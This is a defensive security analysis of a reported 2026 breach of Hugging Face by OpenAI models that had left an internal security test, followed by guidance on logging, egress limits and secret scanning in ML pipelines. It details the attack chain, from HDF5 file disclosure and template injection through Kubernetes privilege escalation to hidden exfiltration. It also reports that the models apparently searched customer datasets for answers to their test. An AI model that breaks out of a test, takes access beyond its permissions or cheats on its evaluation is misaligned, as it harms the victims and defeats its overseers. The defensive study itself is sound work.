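On July 11, 2026, a group of OpenAI models that had left an internal security test broke into Hugging Face. The malicious code arrived in a dataset, not in a software package as in the LiteLLM attacks. The uploaded data made one of Hugging Face's processing jobs disclose its own files and then run code. By the end of that day, the models had full control of two of Hugging Face's internal clusters.

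### Why the worker opened strangers' files

Hugging Face lists about 1.13 million datasets on its public site, where visitors can preview a dataset and filter the list by format or number of rows. Previews and row counts require opening the files, so Hugging Face runs programs called workers that read uploaded datasets and convert them into a common form. The uploader, who can be a stranger to Hugging Face, supplies both the data and a configuration that tells the worker which files to read and how.

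Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, describes as conveniences the two features that the intruder abused. Chizhik argues that a company needs the same controls for processing outside data as for a CI runner, the machine that builds and tests code in a CI/CD system. Engineers know that a build machine runs other people's code, but a dataset converter appears only to read data, so they may be less careful about what else it can access.

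Acme's nightly training job reads features that Acme made itself. If Acme let its business customers upload spreadsheets, the job that opened them would face the same risk as Hugging Face's worker.

### From reading data to running code

Hugging Face's two accounts of the breach describe the attack paths in the worker differently. *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes two "code-execution paths". According to the summary of *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (July 27, 2026), quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), one path let the attacker read local files, and only the other let it run code.

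The intruder first tried to make the worker fetch network addresses, including the metadata service. According to Elastic, a list of permitted web addresses blocked these attempts. The intruder then uploaded data in HDF5, a format for large datasets in which one file can refer to data stored in another. The references pointed to files on the worker's own system, and the worker read them as if they were part of the dataset and returned their contents. The list did not block this because it covered only remote addresses.

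The worker returned its source code and environment variables. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) reports that the variables included AWS keys and a fixed password for an internal database. Delinea sells credential-management tools, so it has a reason to emphasize credentials, but this part of its account follows Hugging Face's own timeline. Hawkins had also found credentials in the environment variables of companies' training machines.

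The second flaw was in the handling of templates, which are text with placeholders that a program fills in. Some template tools can also evaluate expressions inside the placeholders. The intruder put a template in a field that should have held a number, and the worker ran the code in it. Accepting only numbers in that field would have blocked this route.

The correction from "code execution" to "file disclosure" matters to defenders. Elastic recommends watching for workers that start unexpected programs, such as command shells or download tools. That could reveal the template attack, but not the HDF5 attack, because the worker only read files and didn't start any new programs. The intruder already had the worker's secrets before running any code.

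### How a container reached the node's credentials

Kubernetes runs containers in small groups called pods, across a cluster of machines called nodes. Programs manage the cluster by sending requests to its control plane, which checks whether the sender is allowed to make them. A pod has an identity in the cluster, called a service account. A node in the cloud also has a cloud role, whose temporary credentials come from the metadata service.

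By default, a pod can often reach that metadata service and get the node's credentials. Rancher's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* lists the managed Kubernetes services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google among those where this is possible. Even a pod with very few permissions of its own may therefore be able to use the node's permissions.

The list of permitted addresses on Hugging Face's worker blocked the metadata service. But the list was part of the data loader, so code running in the pod could contact the service without using the loader.

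Hugging Face used EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. The security company Calif explains that EKS maps AWS identities to permissions in the cluster. The intruder could therefore also use the node's cloud credentials to send requests to the control plane as the node.

A node can request credentials for service accounts because it has to supply them to the pods it runs. The intruder used this to get credentials for the storage driver, the component that connects storage to pods. The credentials were valid for 24 hours, and the driver's role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The intruder created one with full privileges and access to the node's disk, which gave it control of the whole machine. The intruder then spread to eleven nodes, using copies that restarted themselves if someone deleted them.

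trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that nearly every step after the first code execution used a credential or permission that the systems were set up to accept. A recent Kubernetes restriction, on by default since version 1.33, limits which services a node can request credentials for. But it does not limit which service account the node can choose, and trackr.live thinks it probably would not have blocked this request.

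A narrower role for the storage driver would have stopped the intruder from using it to create pods. An admission rule, which a cluster applies to a request after checking the sender's permissions, would also have stopped this, but Hugging Face had no rule to reject pods with full privileges or access to a node's disk. Such a rule needs exceptions, each of which should name a specific system component that legitimately requires that access.

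As in the Hugging Face breach, attackers in a 2025 intrusion at a cryptocurrency exchange stole a token and moved to other systems. Unit 42, which investigated the intrusion, warns that an attacker can combine small mistakes, such as overly permissive tokens and weak separation between workloads, to get from one pod to full control of a cluster.

### How one cluster led to others

Delinea and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* give times for the main steps on July 11.

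| Time (UTC) | What the intruder obtained |
|---|---|
| 10:10 | The worker pod's own cluster credentials |
| 19:53 | Full control of a node |
| 19:59 | Access to an internal database, using the password from the worker's environment |
| 20:23–21:32 | The cluster's stored secrets, including one object with 136 keys |
| 21:23 | A connection to the company's private network |
| 22:43 | Full control of two clusters, within one second |

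Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys in objects called secrets. Encrypting them on disk protects them from someone who steals the disk, but the control plane decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it, according to trackr.live. One object held 136 keys, so a single permitted read exposed them all.

One of those keys let machines join the company's private network. According to Delinea, the intruder used it for 181 enrollments during the attack. In a post excerpted in skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *Tailscale didn't stop the Hugging Face intrusion*, Tailscale, which makes the network software, asks why anyone could access long-lived keys at all. One solution it proposes is a vault that receives a long-lived key once, never gives it back, and issues only short-lived credentials.

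Another key belonged to an internal service that connected to Hugging Face's clusters. The company had given this service the same credential for many clusters and, by mistake, full control of each one. The intruder therefore did not have to get from pod to node again in each cluster. Delinea reports that the intruder reached most of the clusters that accepted the credential.

The intruder also found a private key for signing identity tokens. Anyone with this key can make new tokens after a stolen one expires. Hugging Face saw forged tokens used only to read the intruder's own private datasets, according to Delinea. trackr.live recommends keeping signing keys in a service that never releases them. The service also has to check who each token is for, what it allows and how long it lasts, because otherwise an attacker who controls a program that can request signatures could have any token signed.

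Finally, the intruder gained write access to a small number of Hugging Face's internal code repositories. It proposed a change targeting the build system, much as the October attacker did at LiteLLM. At Hugging Face, rules on what the build system could run prevented malicious changes to its scripts, and no unauthorized change reached a release.

Several other controls held, and none of them depended on anyone noticing an alert. Delinea reports that the node's cloud role did not allow any of the changes the intruder tried to make to cloud resources. Hugging Face's systems denied 84 operations on stores of credentials and cluster keys. The intruder never reached the main production database, which accepted connections only from approved addresses over a private link.

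### Reported harm and customer data

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruder between July 9 and July 13, but this count doesn't measure the damage. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says the intruder entered the company's production systems only on July 11. According to noze's daily counts, at most about 12,700 of the actions took place from that day on. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) says most of the 17,600 actions failed, and Delinea counts only 271 in the phases that reached the wider internal systems.

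On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site), and said its container images and published packages were clean. It was still investigating whether the intruder had accessed customers' or partners' data.

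According to the July 27 account, the intruder accessed five customer datasets, along with operational records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face reported no access to other customer content. The datasets' names and files suggest they were connected to the problems and solutions in the test that the OpenAI models were taking, so the models were probably looking for answers.

Hugging Face first said that the datasets contained solutions, and Elastic and noze repeat that description. On July 30, the company weakened it to an apparent connection, which appears to be its latest public finding on customer data. Outside forensic specialists supported the investigation, but noze notes that the July 27 report is the victim's own account, not an independent analysis.

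Tampering with a file changes its digest. noze reports that Hugging Face's published images and packages matched their expected digests, which is good evidence that nobody had replaced them. Checking digests can't detect copying, because it leaves the original unchanged, so investigators depend on records of who read a file and what left the network.

Those records can be incomplete or hard to read. Hugging Face found no sign of bulk extraction from the internal database in its network flow logs, which record connections and amounts of data but not the contents. Small thefts can go unnoticed in normal traffic. For instance, if each of the 136 keys were 100 bytes long, they would total less than 14 kilobytes.

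The intruder also sent its output through Hugging Face's own API and datasets, and compressed and scrambled much of the data. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding the data. If such a scan had a 25% chance of finding each stolen secret, independently of the others, it would miss all the secrets in a theft of three 0.75³ ≈ 42% of the time. The real chance of missing all three could be higher, because a scan that cannot decode a message will probably miss every secret in it.

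Decoding the traffic made the later findings much stronger, but the investigators could decode only what they had. They reconstructed the attack partly from the intruder's own logs, only some of which they recovered. The finding of "no evidence of bulk extraction" therefore does not rule out data theft. Some credentials certainly left Hugging Face, because the intruder used the node's temporary cloud credentials from outside addresses.

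### Detection and response

Hugging Face uses language models to sort security alerts and look for connections between them. In its first account, the company credited this system with detecting the intrusion. In its later account, it added that the system connected the signals but, in a passage Delinea quotes, "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality and trigger the on-call team." The accounts can both be true, since the system could have recognized the attack that Saturday night without alerting the on-call team.

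The intruder's last recovered action came on Monday, July 13, nearly 40 hours after it gained control of the two clusters. By then, the security team had cut off its network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe alert pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face fixed both flaws in the worker, rebuilt the compromised nodes, introduced stricter admission rules and blocked pods from reaching the metadata service. Delinea reports that the company then replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the intruder had not accessed. It wiped and rebuilt one core cluster as a precaution, and began rebuilding the service whose shared credential had given access to the other clusters. This broad response was reasonable because the company could not show exactly where every stolen credential had been used.

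Replacing a signing key does not always take effect at once. Services that check tokens may keep a copy of the old public key. According to trackr.live, they can continue to accept forged tokens until they refresh that copy or the tokens expire. Before an emergency, a team should know how long each service keeps its copy.

The investigators first gave the attack logs to hosted AI models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the models' safety rules blocked many of the requests because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attack data or stolen credentials had to leave its environment.

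Hugging Face does not see this as an argument against safety rules on hosted models. It recommends that, before an incident, defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves. They could test it on records from a past attack or a practice exercise, since a model that handles ordinary code well may still refuse to analyze an attack.

### A safer worker

Fixing the two flaws prevents the same attack, but a program that reads many file formats will probably have other flaws. A worker is safer if an attacker who takes it over gains little. The table shows how five properties would have affected the stages of the Hugging Face breach.

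| Property of the worker | Stage it would have stopped | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| No standing secrets | Stealing the AWS keys and logging in to the database with the stolen password | Read the worker's source code and run code in it |
| No access to the node's credentials | Acting as the node and requesting the storage driver's credentials | Misuse the worker's own identity |
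| Its own narrow identity | Using the worker's credentials to explore the cluster or reach other data | Read the current upload and falsify its result |
| No general network access | Contacting the metadata service, the database and outside servers from the worker | Hide data in the worker's normal output |
| Disposable after each file | Keeping a foothold in the worker | Act until the worker finishes |

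A worker can get its input and save its result without holding the credentials for either. A separate trusted program can fetch the upload, pass it to the worker and collect the result, as SageMaker does when network isolation is on. The trusted program must treat the result as untrusted, like the upload, and must not run any code the result contains.

If the worker must fetch its own data, it should have an identity that can read only the current dataset and write only to one result location. Its credentials should expire soon after the job is expected to end. Kubernetes normally places a service account's credentials in every pod, so a team should turn this off for workers that never need to contact the control plane.

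Restricting a worker's permissions is not enough if other identities on the same node have broad permissions. The intruder gained control of the node through the storage driver's role, not the worker's. Teams should run workers that open untrusted files on separate nodes from sensitive services, and limit the permissions of system components that have to run alongside those workers.

**Node credentials.** dylanmtaylor.pages.dev's *Blocking Instance Metadata Service Access from Kubernetes Pods* (2025) recommends using network rules to block pods from the metadata service and testing the block from inside a pod. Blocking access everywhere can break programs that rely on the node's identity. The author's own cluster runs one such program and does not support separate cloud identities for pods. For production clusters shared by several teams, the post describes separate identities as worth the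 extra cost and work.

Blocking these requests is more reliable than waiting for an alert. Microsoft explains that AI workloads often have legitimate reasons to request cloud credentials, so a request from a compromised pod looks routine. A dataset converter with no cloud identity has no legitimate reason to request them.

Without general network access, the intruder's code could not have downloaded more tools or connected to the internal database from the worker. But the HDF5 attack would still have worked, because the worker returned the stolen files in its normal output, so the secrets would still need to be removed. The trusted program that collects results could also limit their size and format, though an attacker might still hide a short password in an ordinary-looking row.

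Deleting a pod after each file removes anything an attacker has changed inside it, but not an attacker who has already taken over the node, as the copies on eleven nodes show. For files from strangers, running each job in a small virtual machine or on a separate node gives stronger protection than a pod on a shared machine, provided the team destroys that virtual machine or node afterward.

Unit 42 examined a shared container service that gave each customer's container its own node because its designers expected some container escapes. The researchers escaped their container but found no other customers' containers on the node and could not contact neighboring nodes. However, the node's credentials let them list the pods and nodes across the cluster. Separate machines are therefore useful only if their credentials also give limited access.

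Starting a new machine for every job takes time, but the delay may be manageable. If a small virtual machine takes two seconds to start, using a new one for each of the 1.13 million datasets on Hugging Face would add about 630 hours of machine time, or a little over six hours of waiting if 100 machines ran at once. The delay would matter most for very small files, since starting the machine could take longer than reading the data. A team could process several files from the same uploader in one machine, but should not mix uploaders, because one person's malicious file could then read or change another person's data.

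## Detecting and limiting theft: logs, registries and outbound traffic

Hugging Face's investigators had to rely on records to find out what the intruder had read or copied. Tests by IBM's X-Force Red team and real attacks on a tool called MLflow show how such records work for the systems that track experiments and store models.

### Stolen logins and model registries

A tracking server records a company's training runs, including their settings, scores and output files. A model registry is a catalogue of the finished models and their versions. MLflow, an open-source program, provides both.

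Hawkins and Thompson describe using stolen credentials to copy models from Azure Machine Learning and Vertex AI, and private datasets from BigML, in X-Force Red's first study, *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (January 2025). They note a lack of public rules for detecting this misuse. Hawkins supplies some in the later study, which also covers SageMaker and MLflow.

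| System | How the attacker got in | What the attacker did | Records that show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | A username and password written in a notebook | Downloaded a registered model | The server's access log, if someone has set it up |
| SageMaker | AWS keys in a public code repository | Downloaded registered models, and replaced one in a further test | CloudTrail, if it includes file reads and writes |
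| Azure Machine Learning | A data scientist's access token, obtained by phishing | Downloaded a model and replaced it | Storage logs, combined with the service's own model and datastore records |

In the MLflow test, the attacker got the model's files without exploiting a software flaw. They took a data scientist's Azure login from a workstation, opened a notebook in Azure Machine Learning and found the MLflow password there in plain text. They then downloaded the files through MLflow's normal API, as the data scientist could have.

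Hawkins's SageMaker query searches for an identity that lists the models, views a model's details, checks a bucket's versioning and reads files, all from one network address within 24 hours. If the same identity also writes a file, it may have replaced a model. In the tests, the query found the data scientist's compromised account.

The query returns nothing if the company hasn't turned on logging of file reads, which AWS leaves off by default. It also requires all of those actions, so it would miss a thief who already knew where the model was and downloaded it directly. One of the MLflow searches looks for the name of IBM's own testing tool, which an attacker could easily change. Searching for all model downloads is harder to evade, but someone then has to separate thefts from ordinary downloads.

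### The MLflow attacks of August 2026

MLflow can send a message to a web address when something happens to a model, such as the release of a new version. Its test function sends a trial message and shows the reply. MLflow checked the address the user entered but followed redirects without checking where they led. An outsider could therefore make the server contact the metadata service and pass back the reply, which could include the machine's cloud credentials.

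MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-64849, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists version 3.15.0 as the fix. According to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, MLflow added protection against such requests in version 3.10.0, but attackers could bypass it.

The flaw became public on August 2 and received its CVE number on August 17. Attacks began within hours of the CVE assignment, and two days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

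Early reports said that every version before 3.15.0 was vulnerable. Rapid7 (2026) later narrowed the range to start at version 3.3.0 and explained that an attacker needs a valid login if the server has MLflow's authentication turned on. Authentication is off by default.

The evidence for the attacks comes from the security company watchTowr. It saw them on honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract attackers, according to Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026). These observations are good evidence that attackers were after cloud credentials, but they don't show how many real servers lost any, and neither report names a victim.

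If the stolen credentials gave access to every bucket, they would expose much more than the server's own models. Some metadata services make this kind of theft harder. Azure checks each request for a header, and AWS lets customers require a token that has to be obtained through a separate request. A simple redirected request would not have that token.

A company checking for a past attack needs both MLflow's access log and the cloud's audit log. The access log should show requests to the test function. The audit log doesn't include the request to the metadata service, because that request never leaves the machine, but it can show someone using the server's role later from an unfamiliar address.

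Updating to 3.15.0 fixes only this flaw. CrowdSec, which collects reports of attacks, counted 129 IP addresses trying to exploit a different MLflow flaw, a missing login check, after July 20. Few companies have a reason to expose their tracking server to the public internet.

### Which records the clouds keep

Cloud audit logs record administrative actions, such as creating a role or deleting a bucket, separately from access to the data itself. Theft shows up in the data access logs, which are mostly off by default.

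| Cloud | Administrative actions | Reads of individual files | Price of file-read records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | On, with 90 days of history free | Off | $0.10 per 100,000 records, plus storage |
| Google Cloud | Always on and free | Off, except for BigQuery | $0.50 per GiB, including up to 30 days of storage |
| Azure | On | Off until the customer adds a diagnostic setting to the storage account | Depends on where the customer sends them |

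The default is meant to limit log volume. A training job may open millions of small files in a night, while an administrator changes a few settings. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* explains that data access logs can be quite large.

For a company like Acme, though, the cost is small. If its jobs made 10 million file requests a month, AWS would charge $10 to record them all. On Google Cloud, the same number of records at 2 KiB each would total about 19 GiB and cost about $9.50. In AWS's own example, 300 million records cost $300. A company with much larger datasets could record only the buckets that hold models and personal data, which is close to what AWS's *WKLD.07* recommends.

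Access records have to be turned on before a theft, because nobody can recover them later. According to AWS re:Post's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear in my CloudTrail Event*, file reads never appear in the event history that the AWS console displays, even after a customer turns the records on. An investigator who looked only there could wrongly conclude that nobody had touched the files. On Google Cloud, resources that anyone can open produce no audit records. If an attacker made a bucket public and then copied it, the log would show the permission change but not the copying.

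An intruder with enough permissions can also delete logs or turn them off. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* suggests keeping the logs in a separate AWS account. This works if the pipeline's administrators can't delete anything in that account. Otherwise, an intruder who steals one administrator's login could delete the logs too. Google Cloud's administrative logs are safer because they can't be turned off, according to its *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*. A sudden stop in the file-read logs should raise an alert.

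### One model or forty

Suppose Acme's evaluation job tests the newest churn model every night. The model has three files, so the log normally shows three reads of model files. The store also holds 39 older models. One night, a malicious library in the job copies everything in the store, and the log shows 120 reads covering 40 models.

If the evaluation step has its own role, this is easy to spot. The role has read one model a night for months, so Acme can set an alert for any day it reads more than two different models. Counting models works better than counting reads or bytes, because a job that retries a failed download reads the same files again, and a new model may be bigger.

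Now suppose that all of Acme's data jobs share one role and together read between 60 and 110 different models on a normal night. On the night of the theft, the other jobs read 65. The malicious library adds at most 39, bringing the total to at most 104. That is within the normal range, so the count no longer reveals the theft that previously stood out forty to one.

Even if someone becomes suspicious, the logs may show only the shared role and not which job used it. The investigator then has to compare the times of the reads with the job schedule, which won't identify the job if several were running at once. Giving each job its own role lets investigators trace reads to a job, and it also limits what a compromised step can copy.

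One weakness of the simple alert is that a patient thief could copy one extra model each night for 39 nights and never read more than two in a day. The job's request specifies the model to test, so a read of any other model is a mistake or a theft. Acme could catch these reads by comparing each one with the request.

The alert may also come too late, because CloudTrail usually takes minutes to deliver its records. If each model is 50 MB, all forty total 2 GB, which takes 16 seconds to copy at 1 Gbit/s. It would be better to put the model under test in its own location each night and let the evaluation role read only that location. Then the other 39 models would be out of reach, and failed attempts to read them would provide a clear alert.

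That still leaves one model the job must be able to read, and the features. Protecting those means controlling what leaves the network.

### Limiting where data can go

The company first removes the job's route to the public internet. The job still needs to reach its storage, so the company adds a private endpoint, a connection to the storage service that stays inside the cloud provider's network.

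A private endpoint for S3 doesn't prevent theft on its own, because without restrictions it can reach any bucket, including the attacker's. The company therefore attaches a policy to the endpoint that allows only its own buckets. Restricting the job's role in the same way is useful but not enough, because malicious code can use an AWS key supplied by the attacker, and the role's policy doesn't apply to requests made with that key. The endpoint's policy still applies to them because it covers every request that passes through.

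If an attacker steals the role's credentials and uses them from a machine outside the company's network, the requests do not pass through the endpoint. The company can block them by configuring its buckets to accept only requests from its own network.

| Attacker's method | No route to the internet | Endpoint allows only the company's buckets | Buckets accept only the company's network |
|---|---|---|---|
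| Send data to a web server | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Upload data to the attacker's own bucket | No effect if an open endpoint exists | Stops it, if the job has no other route | No effect |
| Read the company's buckets from outside with stolen credentials | No effect | No effect | Stops it |

Each method of stealing data needs a different control, so a company that adopts only one control is probably still exposed to the other methods. Google Cloud combines several of these controls in a service perimeter. An administrator sets a boundary around a group of projects, and Google's services block requests that cross it, even if the credentials are valid.

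These rules block some legitimate traffic at first, because jobs download packages and public models, and some cloud services read buckets on the customer's behalf from the services' own networks. Acme could copy its approved packages into a private repository and run a new perimeter in Google's trial mode, which logs the requests the perimeter would have blocked but lets them through.

An attacker can also steal data through services that the job is allowed to use. If the job can upload to a code-hosting site, the attacker can send the data to their own account on that site. The intruder at Hugging Face used the company's own datasets and API similarly.

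Microsoft (2026) found another example while investigating an intrusion into Kestra, an orchestrator. The attacker ran commands through a malicious workflow, then encoded the results and saved them in Kestra's own settings store. Monitoring only for connections to unfamiliar addresses would have missed that step, although the attacker also installed a cryptocurrency miner, which is much easier to detect.

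### Limiting how fast data can leave

Large models are slow to copy, and a defender can make them slower. The time needed is

t = 8S / R

where S is the size in bytes, R is the speed in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. For a 1 TB model at 100 Mbit/s, this gives 8 × 10¹² / 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 10 Gbit/s, it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A cap of 100 Mbit/s therefore gives the security team most of a day to notice, where an uncapped connection gives it less time than a meeting.

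The formula can also give the cap needed for a given response time. Hugging Face's security team needed nearly 40 hours to cut off the intruder after two clusters were taken over. To prevent the theft of a complete 1 TB model in that time, the cap would have to be below 8 × 10¹² / 144,000, or about 56 Mbit/s. A team that responds within an hour could allow roughly forty times as much. Faster alerts can partly substitute for lower caps, and vice versa. A cap is of little use if the alert doesn't page anyone, as happened with Hugging Face's AI-assisted triage that weekend.

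The cap has to cover the combined traffic through all the exits. If Acme limited each of twenty machines to 100 Mbit/s, an attacker who controlled them all could send 2 Gbit/s and finish in 67 minutes. Attackers can also shrink the model first by storing its 16-bit weights at 4 bits each. This reduces the model's quality somewhat, but it cuts the size by about three quarters and the transfer time from 22 hours to less than six. A daily limit on the total amount sent also helps. At 50 GB a day, the full model would take 20 days to send and the smaller version five.

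In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND recommended keeping all copies of model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. To defend against the most capable states, it also advised starting work on physical limits to the bandwidth between the networks that hold weights and the outside world.

A year later, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had begun using preliminary bandwidth controls of this kind. They restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its model weights, and unusual traffic can trigger a block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal a model before anyone noticed. It also reported that setting limits had forced it to learn which data was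 leaving its systems and why. Anthropic sensibly did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't run the arithmetic above for its models.

For most pipelines, the weakness of a cap is that the valuable things are small.

| What the attacker copies | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s | Time at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1 TB | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| Acme's forty models | 2 GB | 160 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
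| Adapter for a language model | 200 MB | 16 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| 136 keys of 100 bytes each | 14 KB | about 1 millisecond | about 0.01 milliseconds |

An adapter, like the ones Unit 42 copied from Vertex AI, may contain everything a company added to its model through fine-tuning, and an attacker can transfer it out in seconds. A password is so small that no practical limit on the volume of outbound traffic would prevent its theft.

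Real attackers split up even these small amounts. In an intrusion into a LiteLLM server that Microsoft investigated, the attacker copied database records of models and keys and sent them out in small encoded pieces. To steal passwords and keys from the server's environment, the attacker's code tried three web-request programs in turn, in case the server lacked one or the network blocked it. Allowing connections only to approved model providers would have been a far better defense than limiting transfer speed.

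So caps suit companies with very large models. Acme, whose whole collection fits on a memory stick, would gain much more from limiting destinations.

### Secrets in the data itself

Credentials are so easy to steal from a pipeline that it is safest to keep them out of it entirely. Companies tend to look for them in source code and settings, but they also turn up in datasets.

*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that Truffle Security searched all 187 million files in Hugging Face's public datasets and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread across 6,003 datasets. If the site had 1.13 million datasets at the time, only about 0.5% were affected, but these include some that many developers use to train language models. The Stack, a code dataset, and its copies held 51,571 of the credentials.

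Truffle Security sells secret-scanning software, so it benefits from alarming numbers. However, it counted only credentials it had tested, a much stricter measure than counting strings that look like keys. It used the credentials only to confirm that they worked and to see sizes and settings, and did not read anyone's files.

Many of the credentials would be of little use to an attacker. Half of the MongoDB databases that the scan could log in to were smaller than about 2.8 MB, and many had names that suggest tutorials. Other credentials were serious, including 8,557 keys for Google Cloud service accounts, 223 GitHub tokens that could change any repository their owners could write to, and 318 tokens that could publish container images on Docker Hub, a public image registry. An attacker could use any of these GitHub or Docker Hub tokens to start an attack like the ones on LiteLLM. The scan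 found no working tokens for PyPI or npm.

Few owners had put their keys in a dataset themselves. Someone had leaked the key in a code repository, on a web page or in a chat with an AI model, and it was then gathered into a large dataset that other people copied. One key that a user had pasted into ChatGPT ended up in 1,131 datasets. About 44% of the credentials were in more than one dataset.

Deleting the key from one dataset therefore achieves almost nothing. The owner has to revoke it, which disables every copy at once. Ayrey points out that Hugging Face scans public uploads and emails the uploader when it finds a working secret, but many people never act on the message. Leaving a key active can do serious harm, as LiteLLM's unrevoked master key shows.

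This is a reason to scan a pipeline's artifacts at two points. Scanning incoming data before training shows whether the team is about to store and copy other people's keys, and scanning everything the pipeline produces before publication catches the team's own. The second scan should cover notebooks, logs and container images as well as datasets, since the password in Hawkins's MLflow test was in a notebook and the secret in Orca's Azure test was in a job log. Scanners can miss encoded or compressed secrets, as the investigators at Hugging Face found, so they are better at catching accidental leaks than deliberate theft.

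### Whether anyone has stolen weights this way

In the real breaches described here, the confirmed losses were mainly credentials and, at Hugging Face, five customer datasets. None included a confirmed theft of model weights through a pipeline job, although researchers have copied weights many times in tests, from SageMaker, Azure Machine Learning, Vertex AI and MLflow.

Model weights have also leaked through people who had permission to hold them. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly. In early 2024, Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an early model. No role or network rule in a training pipeline would have stopped either leak.

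The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Copying a model leaves the original intact, and a company that never logged file reads would be unlikely to notice. Stolen credentials are easier to discover because the thief has to use them, and sooner or later the owner gets a bill or an alert. A model thief can run the copy on their own machines for years without contacting the owner's systems again.
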